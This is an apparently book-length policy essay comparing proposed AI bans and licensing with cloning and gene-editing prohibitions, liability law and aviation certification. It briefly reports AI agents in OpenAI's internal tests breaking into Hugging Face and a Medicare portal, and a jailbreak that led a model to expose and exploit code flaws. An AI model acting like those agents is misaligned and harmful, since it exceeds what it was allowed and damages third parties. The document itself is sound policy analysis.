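The rules for aircraft, drugs and recombinant DNA all assume that people will develop the technology and need to do so safely. Supporters of prohibition argue that nobody should build certain AI systems, at least until scientists know much more about how to control them. They point out that people have turned down powerful technologies before. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys in 2017, yet nobody has shown that a cloned human baby exists.

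### What a ban would cover

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, listed human cloning among the technologies that humanity could have pursued but chose not to develop, or stopped developing. The list also includes eugenics, advanced biological weapons and heritable gene editing, which means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. He wants people to make the same choice about superintelligence, for six reasons:

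1. Developers could build AI that outperforms human experts within a few years.
2. Such systems could cause anything from severe social disruption to human extinction, and people would probably lose control of them.
3. People can get nearly all the benefits they want from less capable AI.
4. Any benefits that do require superhuman AI can wait, but once someone builds it there is probably no going back.
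5. Less capable systems have risks too, but good government can probably manage them.
6. Governments can enforce a limit, because training the most capable models takes scarce and expensive hardware.

The history of cloning supports only the claim that a limit can work. Aguirre argues separately that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous, because rival governments would see it as a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy it.

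Aguirre would cap the computation used to train a model and how fast the model runs. He argued for stopping at about the level of GPT-4, which took roughly 10²⁵ operations to train. A top consumer graphics card of the time would need about a thousand years to perform that many, so the cap would not have affected ordinary computer users. Developers have since trained models well above that level, and the same cap would now stop them from training replacements for products people already use.

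In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded and runs, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry among the signatories. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

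In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans said developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% do not want a race to build it. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who favored unregulated development, but many of the 95% might be content with regulation.

The AI safety institute MIRI has drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is strict enough to rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

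The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer could then train it without telling anyone. Countries that banned human cloning could leave most of the underlying biological research unrestricted.

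US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Sanders' office had announced the bill a few weeks earlier in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

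| Proposal | What it would prohibit | When the prohibition could end |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Training or running a neural network above set limits on computation | When an international agency judges a higher limit safe |
| Future of Life Institute | Developing superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that leads toward superintelligence | When the danger of catastrophe has passed, possibly after decades |
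| Sanders and Casar | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Never, though the pause on other advanced AI would end once rules are in place |

The proposals define superintelligence differently. The Future of Life Institute means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Aguirre thought that GPT-4 and its rivals already matched typical humans across many tasks in 2023. If a court agreed with him, the bill would outlaw products already on sale.

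Several current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. It was still unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Other supporters of a ban mostly cite weapons instead of cloning. Scher and colleagues point to restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research, and Sanders and Casar compare their proposed prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The *If Anyone Builds It* piece *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* argues that banning one more technology would no more lead to totalitarianism than nuclear treaties did. But both kinds of weapon exist, and governments have used them. Human cloning is a more encouraging example because its prohibition seems to have completely succeeded.

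### What holds back human cloning

To clone an animal, scientists take an egg, remove the nucleus (which holds nearly all of its DNA) and replace it with the nucleus of a cell from the animal they want to copy. If the egg starts dividing, they transfer the embryo to a surrogate mother. This is called reproductive cloning. In research cloning, scientists instead take stem cells from the early embryo.

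Dozens of countries have made human reproductive cloning a crime. Britain and Japan set maximum sentences of ten years. French law calls it a crime against the human species and allows up to 30 years. Since 2021, China's criminal code has allowed up to seven years in prison for implanting a cloned or gene-edited human embryo. A 1998 European protocol prohibiting human cloning binds the countries that have ratified it.

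No worldwide treaty bans reproductive cloning, although France and Germany proposed one at the United Nations in 2001. Hardly any government wanted to defend the practice, but the United States and others insisted that the treaty ban research cloning too, and countries that allowed such research refused. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration calling on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain and China voted against it, although neither wanted to permit reproductive cloning.

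The US Congress divided in the same way. The House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate could not agree on whether the ban should cover research. The United States therefore has no federal law against cloning a person. About a dozen states ban it, and federal rules forbid spending public money on it. In 1998 the FDA announced that anyone who wanted to clone a person would need its permission, though some lawyers doubt it has this authority.

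Scientists also discourage one another from cloning humans. In 2001 Ian Wilmut, who led the team that cloned Dolly the sheep, co-wrote an article in *Science* titled "Don't Clone Humans!" A researcher who ignored the warning would risk losing jobs, grants and the chance to publish. In a Gallup poll that year, 88% of Americans called human cloning morally wrong.

The United States has never had a federal ban on human cloning, yet no cloned baby has been born there in the almost 30 years since Dolly, so criminal law cannot be the only reason. Cloning is also dangerous, and few people want it.

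Wilmut's team started with 277 reconstructed eggs. Only 29 grew into embryos fit to transfer, and those produced one lamb, Dolly, born in July 1996. Monkeys were harder to clone, and it was not until January 2018 that scientists in Shanghai announced the birth of two macaques, the first primates cloned by Dolly's method. They had transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogates, which led to six pregnancies and two healthy births.

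Those embryos came from the cells of a fetus. Copying a living adult would require adult cells, and when the Shanghai team tried that with 42 surrogates, only two monkeys were born and both soon died. If the results in people were similar, a doctor would have to ask dozens of women to risk miscarriage or the death of a newborn, perhaps without producing one healthy child.

A few people said they had tried to clone humans anyway. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never allowed anyone to test her DNA. In 2009 the fertility specialist Panayiotis Zavos said he had transferred cloned embryos to four women, none of whom had a lasting pregnancy.

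Even a safe procedure might attract few customers. A clone is essentially an identical twin born years later, and most infertile couples can have children through in vitro fertilization (IVF) or with donated eggs or sperm. Some people pay about $50,000 to clone a dead pet, but the wish to copy a loved one has not created much of a market for human clones. Medicine also lost little from prohibition, because in 2007 scientists found a way to turn ordinary human skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, which removed much of the need for research cloning.

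### Heritable gene editing, where there are customers

Heritable gene editing is a better test than human cloning of whether a prohibition can hold when people want what it bans. Some families badly want to avoid passing on a disease, and investors see a business opportunity. The main tool is CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen point and became widely available in the early 2010s.

In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. The organizers concluded that it would be irresponsible to try to create a baby with edited genes until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society that the use was appropriate. Ten years later, the Future of Life Institute set nearly the same two conditions for developing superintelligence. Neither statement specifies who decides when the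 conditions have been met.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus rely on to enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child the following year. The children did not need the procedure, since doctors can already prevent a father from passing HIV to his child by washing the sperm. The edits also did not match the natural mutation that protects some people from the virus, and tests suggested that not all of the twins' cells carried the same changes.

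The news broke in November 2018, just before a second summit, in Hong Kong. By then several American scientists had known about the plan or the pregnancy, and none had raised a public alarm. China had official guidelines against such experiments but no law that specifically made them a crime, so in December 2019 a court convicted He Jiankui of practicing medicine illegally. The court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000.

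The organizers of the Hong Kong summit called He's experiment irresponsible, but they also said it was time to define a "translational pathway" from laboratory research to clinical trials. Some scientists thought this was the wrong response. In March 2019, eighteen of them, including Paul Berg, who had led the moratorium on recombinant DNA, called for a global moratorium on heritable editing while countries agreed on how to handle it. In 2025, three organizations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year halt.

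In the United States, the main legal obstacle to heritable gene editing is a clause that Congress has attached to the annual budget since late 2015. It forbids the FDA to spend money reviewing any trial that involves a human embryo with a heritable genetic change. The law treats any application for such a trial as never received, and the trial cannot legally begin without the FDA's permission. Scientists can still edit embryos in the laboratory with private money. A budget clause is also easier to undo than a criminal law. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause, and the full committee restored it a few weeks later.

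### The embryo-editing companies in late 2026

In June 2025 about 100 people met in Berkeley, California, to discuss the future of human reproduction. They were interested in making children smarter and stronger as well as in preventing disease, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Reporters soon identified three American start-ups that hoped to edit embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive.

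Two of them have since closed. Bootstrap Bio ran out of money in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics broke up after a dispute between its founders. Neither had announced a scientific breakthrough, according to a Financial Times report relayed in 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026). Preventive raised almost $30 million in 2025 from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman and his husband. The company says it will establish whether embryo editing is safe before it sells anything.

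Cathy Tie, one of Manhattan's founders, started another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. Its scientists in New York take stem cells from donated embryos and test which editing tools can correct a harmful mutation. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Tie hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to drop the budget clause. She was once personally involved with He Jiankui but says he has no part in the company.

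NPR also interviewed Nicole and Asaf Ezra, a couple who donated three embryos to Origin and invested in it. Nicole has an inherited condition that can lead to colorectal cancer, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. They have gone through several rounds of IVF to find an embryo without the mutation. They found one, but the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage.

Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, says editing would help only "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of people, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian article *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. The same article describes a couple with eight otherwise normal embryos, of which only three lacked the father's gene for a nerve disease. The couple want three or four children, and three embryos probably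 won't be enough.

The market could grow if parents wanted more than freedom from disease. Nucleus Genomics charges $9,999 to screen embryos for disease risks and for traits such as eye color and IQ. It is also paying for gene-editing research at Columbia University and hopes to offer editing one day. Screening does not change an embryo's genes, but a fertility doctor quoted in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* says most of her patients want the test once they hear about it.

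The prohibition has slowed the business. Most of the world's largest economies forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and one of Manhattan's founders says regulatory uncertainty can deter investors. A ban can therefore work long before anyone goes to court, by making it harder to raise money. But Bootstrap's founder expected the first customers to travel to countries with looser rules on IVF. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, told NPR she fears this kind of "genome-editing tourism" will come next.

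Some governments are now closing legal gaps. In July 2026 Japan passed a law that makes it a crime to transfer an edited embryo into a person's body, with penalties from July 2027, according to UA.News' *日本将对生殖系基因组编辑实施惩罚措施*. Basic research remains legal. South Africa has not settled the question. In 2025 its health research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines after critics asked for wider consultation. Participants at a national meeting in October 2026 discussed when, if ever, the country should allow the practice (Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026)). That same month two American bioethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, called for international rules with credible enforcement, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

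Aguirre therefore overstates the case by listing heritable editing among the technologies that people declined to develop. One scientist has already done it, and companies are openly preparing to try again. Still, the prohibition has held up fairly well under moderate pressure. Eight years after He's announcement, no clinic openly offers edited babies, even though the tools have become more precise and some parents would pay for editing.

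### Whether a taboo on superintelligence could last

Skeptics think the cloning ban lasted because it was cheap to keep. Their argument has five premises:

1. A prohibition lasts when few people want the forbidden thing and others lose little by going without it.
2. Both were true of human cloning.
3. Neither is true of superintelligence, because companies and governments expect enormous gains from it and each step toward it brings in money.
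4. AI does not disgust people as cloning does, and the chips and skills it requires have many uses that nobody objects to.
5. One cloned baby would not end the prohibition on cloning, but one superintelligence could make a ban on AI pointless.

If these premises are right, the absence of cloned people is weak evidence that an AI ban would hold. The premise about cloning is well supported. Embryo editing shows that a prohibition can hold despite some demand, but it has attracted far less money than AI. The $10 billion in spending that triggers the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties is more than 300 times what Preventive raised.

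Aguirre argues that people would lose less than they think. The most useful scientific systems are often narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He also expects companies to combine several limited models into more capable systems that people can still inspect. If he is right, these systems could offer most of the benefit of AI without the disputed step, as reprogrammed skin cells did for stem cell research. He accepts that some advances, such as new cures, would probably come more slowly, so a ban would still harm some people. A company that expects to win the race also has little reason to settle for the benefits everyone else would get.

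A ban would not have to cover every gamer and scientist who uses the same kinds of chips as AI developers. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring only for groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Deciding where to draw the line is harder. Transferring a cloned embryo is a distinct act, whereas AI systems become more capable by degrees, and Aguirre doubts that there is a clear boundary between superhuman AI and much more powerful systems. A limit on computation creates a boundary, though it is somewhat arbitrary.

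The skeptics' last premise may be their strongest. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and governments strengthened their laws afterwards. If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, a single violation could leave no chance to recover in this way. Scher and colleagues therefore want intrusive verification and a threat of force against violators, neither of which the prohibition on cloning has needed.

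Supporters of a ban reply that extreme danger could create a taboo even without disgust. Nobody thought a cloned baby might kill everyone on Earth. If political leaders came to believe that superintelligence might, they would see building it as suicidal, and refusing would no longer mean giving up a prize. Attitudes can also change quickly, as they did toward eugenics, which was respectable in much of Europe and America until the Nazis' crimes discredited it. Fear of a disaster persuaded the mirror-life researchers to stop, although they had no investors to answer to.

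So far, fear has not had this effect on AI companies. Scher and colleagues note that Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and that Elon Musk has suggested he joined the race because it would go on without him. Both men believe the danger is serious. But a leader who sees a 10% chance of disaster and expects a rival to go ahead anyway may still prefer to build the technology first.

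Evidence of danger is also harder to see with AI than with cloning. Anyone could understand the 276 failed attempts behind Dolly, but a dangerous AI system might seem helpful until it was too late to stop it. The taboo on eugenics formed only after mass murder, and supporters of an AI ban need a taboo to form before a comparable disaster.

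## The case against borrowing these models

Certification and prohibition both control the AI model itself. Many skeptics think that is the wrong target, and others distrust the people who would control it. These critics include two computer scientists, a White House adviser, the head of the leading AI chip company and a policy writer who now works at OpenAI. Their objections got a test case in June 2026, when the US government held back two companies' newest models without publishing a standard for either decision.

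### Rules for uses instead of models

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose benefits and risks come mainly from how people deploy it.

One of their examples is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. The attacker might use a model to study social media profiles and then write a persuasive message. Marketers make the same requests, and the steps are connected only in the attacker's own software, so neither the model nor an official testing it before release could tell the two uses apart. A model that refused such requests would refuse marketers too. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the message no matter what wrote it.

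If harm depends on use, an airliner is a poor comparison because its use is already known. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer that each field's regulators hold AI to that field's standards. They point to self-driving cars, where officials could revoke a company's license to operate. Cruise lost its license and fell behind Waymo, which had a better safety record. Licensing still requires approval, but for driving rather than for training a model.

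They count licenses to build or distribute powerful AI as nonproliferation, an attempt to limit who can obtain a technology. They expect it to fail because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become harsher every year. It could also leave everyone dependent on a few models, so that a shared flaw could affect many users at once, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find weaknesses in their software.

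Narayanan and Kapoor answered the writer Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). Thompson accepted much of their economic argument but thought some AI products might be too dangerous to sell. They replied that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so a restriction would delay access by months at most. They conceded that voluntary evaluations before release could give defenders useful time to prepare. They also support transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which puts them closer to the moderate regulators than their title suggests.

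Thompson's best point is that even developers do not know in advance what a new model will be able to do. A hospital or bank regulator can't prepare for an ability that nobody has noticed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and broke into the Medicare portal in 2026 were also working on OpenAI's internal tests, so there was no customer or point of use to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected a system that broke rules on a minor task to be shut down and redesigned immediately, long before anyone trusted it with more important work. OpenAI did shut down the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, but only after the agents had broken into another company. The argument for regulating use is strong against a release test meant to catch every misuse, but much weaker against supervision of what happens inside the laboratories.

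### Whom a license would protect

David Sacks drew on an old idea in economics when he called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit.

Stigler's explanation was that companies have more reason than customers to pay attention to regulation. Suppose a rule raises prices by $1 billion a year, and four companies share the gain at the expense of 100 million customers. Each customer loses $10, which is too little to justify writing to Congress. Each company gains $250 million and can easily afford lobbyists. Officials therefore hear mostly from the companies. He thought that an industry with enough political power would use it to keep out new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled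 airline routes and fares and had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

A licensing body for AI could also end up serving the interests of today's leading companies if they helped design it. They would supply much of its expertise and could favor tests that their own models already pass.

Current proposals try to avoid favoring incumbents by exempting smaller companies. Under the FRONTIER Act's spending and revenue thresholds, a start-up has fewer obligations than OpenAI or Google, the reverse of what Stigler's theory would predict. But the start-up loses this advantage as it grows. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.1% for one that earns $20 billion. Anthropic's framework would also cover a company with no revenue if it exceeded the thresholds for training computation and research spending,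 and a serious challenger would probably have to exceed both.

Stigler also expected industries to seek rules against substitutes for their products. For the leading AI companies, the obvious substitute is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer cannot switch off copies that other people are running, so Jayapal's requirement for emergency shutdown controls could effectively ban high-risk open-weight models from developers of any size.

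*‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a Financial Times column in The Irish Times, grants that AI executives may be hoping for a "cosy cartel, with captured regulators", but argues that societies rightly regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear plants despite similar suspicions. Stigler's own example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, also supports the case for borrowing these models. The board decided whether the public needed another airline, while the FAA judged whether aircraft were safe. Congress began dismantling the board's controls in 1978, and new airlines entered the market while the FAA went on certifying aircraft. An AI safety agency would not need power over prices or the number of competitors. Jayapal's charters are closer to the board's controls, because Congress would decide which of the largest companies could operate.

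The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says opposition to the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act came from industry groups as well as labor and civil society. This is only weak evidence against regulatory capture, since an industry group can include the smaller companies that Sacks expects to lose out.

### Whether liability law is enough

On 15 September 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a San Francisco conference that the industry needs no new laws or regulations (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He explained his view in an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. Huang thinks a company that believes its product is unsafe should not launch it, and that governments should apply the many laws they already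 have. He would shut down a laboratory that cannot contain its experiments, and he warned of civil and even criminal liability.

Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies compete to buy, so Huang has an obvious interest in a fast race, but his argument has merit. Breaking into someone's computer is already a crime, and the victim can sue even if no regulator foresaw that kind of harm. Liability also means that the people who know the product best are responsible for finding safeguards.

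American courts describe this incentive with a simple rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $100 million, so the company should buy a $50 million safeguard that would remove the risk.

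But suppose the company has only $100 billion to pay claims. Its own expected cost is then 1/10,000 × $100 billion, or $10 million, and the safeguard no longer looks worth buying. Victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses, and no payment could compensate those who died. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, but only up to the amount insurers agreed to cover. Liability works best for harms that a company can pay for and survive, while the proposals for certification mostly concern harms that it can't.

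In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, a policy writer at OpenAI, identifies another problem. A developer may discover a small risk of disaster that nobody outside the company has noticed. If fixing it would be expensive, the developer has a reason to keep quiet so that it can later tell a court the risk was not reasonably foreseeable. Ball also doubts that juries can settle technical questions on which leading experts disagree.

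Drug law shows what can happen when a country relies on existing laws. In 1937 the FDA could seize the poisonous sulfanilamide medicine only because its label said "elixir", which falsely implied that the liquid contained alcohol.

Huang's threat to close unsafe laboratories also requires someone to find out which ones are unsafe. OpenAI was slow to realize that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a court would normally have learned much later. Acting on his position would require inspectors with access to the laboratories, which is much of what supporters of new laws want.

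### What analogies leave out

Ball objects to the analogies themselves. He helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has been OpenAI's Head of Strategic Futures since 6 July 2026, according to *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), an announcement by his previous employer, the Foundation for American Innovation. He raised this objection in 2025, when he was also a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that explores private governance of AI.

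Ball argues that AI will probably make new ways of governing possible, because governing is largely mental work and AI automates mental work. People who start from how cars or airplanes are regulated will design institutions around what officials could do in the past. He suggests that software might one day write contracts and settle disputes over them, but he does not claim to know what the best methods will be. He compares asking today's policymakers to design the system to asking the ancient Greeks to write a Beethoven sonata.

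There is already some evidence for this. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack relied on an AI model to read most of the transcripts, although the same model had carried out some of the activity in question. An AI tool can make an inspector much faster, but someone still has to establish that the tool is reliable, and the inspector may be depending on the company being inspected.

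Ball's own remedy is also less novel than his argument. A state would license private bodies to set safety standards, certify developers that volunteered and audit them every year. Certified developers would be protected from most lawsuits unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The state could revoke a negligent certifier's license. Ball credits earlier work on regulatory markets, and the design resembles the delegation that the FAA has practiced for decades, so aviation's experience is useful after all. In his version, however, a developer that dislikes the standards can leave and lose only its legal protection. That may be tolerable for ordinary products, but the developers most likely to leave are those whose models would fail the standards.

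His warning is still a good reason not to write particular methods into a statute, so that evaluators can adopt better ones. But it does not show that evaluators can do without the power to refuse a release.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: a gate with no published standard

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and a framework for developers to voluntarily submit unreleased models. A Hoover Institution paper notes that the order forbids interpreting it as authorizing mandatory licensing.

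Ten days later, a letter from the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had just released. The ban applied even inside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern.

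The US government used export control, which lets it restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known time the United States had used the power in this way.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, another law firm's account, the jailbreak led the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. According to the summary *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

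The government first restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Steptoe reports, Anthropic agreed to search for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government. The Commerce Department's AI testers had also examined a new safety filter.

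Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its release, a first for an American AI company. On 26 June, OpenAI offered the model to about 20 government-approved companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a broad release within weeks, which officials supported unless further testing raised concerns. Officials were approving customers case by case, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* describes their criteria as unclear.

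OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026), and no order compelled it. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report that officials had also tried to persuade Anthropic before they sent the letter. By late June, OpenAI could see that refusing might lead to a similar letter.

Opponents of licensing could say the episode confirmed their fears. The Fable order fits all three signs of an extraordinary intervention that Narayanan and Kapoor had listed in May: it targets a harm that has not happened, burdens people who did not cause it, and bypasses the normal process of government.

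In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written shortly before he started at OpenAI, Ball complained that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to show. He expected the officials to keep saying no until they had a standard. Delay is expensive because companies earn back much of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market. He also argued that developers improve safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model, which they cannot do while it is withheld. Yet he called the government's security concerns legitimate and wanted clear, predictable rules.

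Supporters of licensing drew a similar lesson about the need for rules. Transformer argued that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but that officials had acted arbitrarily and after the release, with no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, described a licensing regime whose existence the government officially denied. He reported that customers in Europe and the United States had become warier of relying on American frontier models, and that more businesses were talking about open models.

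The episode is therefore weak evidence about FAA certification, because an aircraft maker agrees on the requirements with the agency before testing begins. It is better evidence about official discretion. Altman had met White House officials in early June to discuss GPT-5.6, while Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Those relationships may have affected how the government treated each company, or the models may have posed different risks. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Stigler's worry is especially relevant here, because a company that cannot prepare for a test will put its effort into winning over the officials.

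The skeptics can answer that officials had no standard because nobody knew how to write a good one. Ball doubted that the administration had the necessary experts, and he thought a standard written in June might be out of date by September. Kahn relayed reports that the government and the leading companies were working on voluntary cybersecurity standards. Congress could give such standards a legal basis and require officials to publish them. Officials would still need tests that distinguish a dangerous jailbreak from a trivial one, and in June the government and Anthropic could not agree which kind they had found.

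## Whether an AI model's safety can be measured well enough to certify

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how to measure a model's safety. Aviation engineers faced a similar problem when computers began to control aircraft, because no practical amount of testing could prove that the software was as safe as the rules required. They dealt with this by examining how people had designed and written the software, but nobody can yet examine a large neural network in that way.

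### Three billion hours without a failure

An airliner's systems must not cause a given kind of catastrophe more than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose engineers wanted to prove this by testing alone. If the chance of failure in any hour is p, the chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the engineers need a failure-free run long enough that a system with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, or n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. For one failure in a billion hours, n is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single unit running day and night.

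Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made this argument about software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that engineers testing one unit would wait an average of ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, to see it fail once. With 10,000 units running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

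They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they are found, measure how quickly the failure rate falls, and project the trend forward. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, 23 fixes would have been enough. But the later bugs appear so rarely that finding the last one would take more than 100,000 years in five of the six programs they considered.

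The other shortcut is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. The chance of a system failure in any hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but it could be as high as one in 100 if they don't. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI developers who use one model to check another face the same problem, since models trained on similar text by similar methods may miss the same things.

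Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. Engineers could accept much less reliable systems or give up on proving reliability by experiment. The computer scientist Littlewood likewise found, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability levels engineers can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". Aviation kept its strict limit but stopped requiring experimental proof. It relies instead on backup systems, design analysis, and code that reviewers can trace to written requirements.

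AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers, because they can copy a model almost for free. A million copies could complete three billion hours of tests in 3,000 hours, or about four months. The computing bill would be enormous, but the number of test hours alone does not make the task impossible.

The harder requirement is that the tests resemble real use. An autopilot receives readings from known sensors within known limits, but a general-purpose model receives whatever people type, and some of them are searching for a request that gets past its safeguards. Even without such attackers, 10,000 test conversations with no failures would show only that the failure rate is probably below three in 10,000. A service that handles a billion conversations a day could still produce 300,000 failures daily. Somebody also has to recognize each failure, and Butler and Finelli note that judging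 an answer often takes longer than producing it.

### How far aviation has got with machine learning

The software standard DO-178C requires developers to trace every requirement to code and tests. If a requirement says that an alarm must sound when the aircraft descends below a certain height with its wheels up, an engineer can point to the line of code that compares the aircraft's height with the limit, and to tests just above and below it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that a machine-learning model learns statistical relationships from its training data. A network may be very good at finding runways in camera images even though no line of code or single parameter in it represents a runway.

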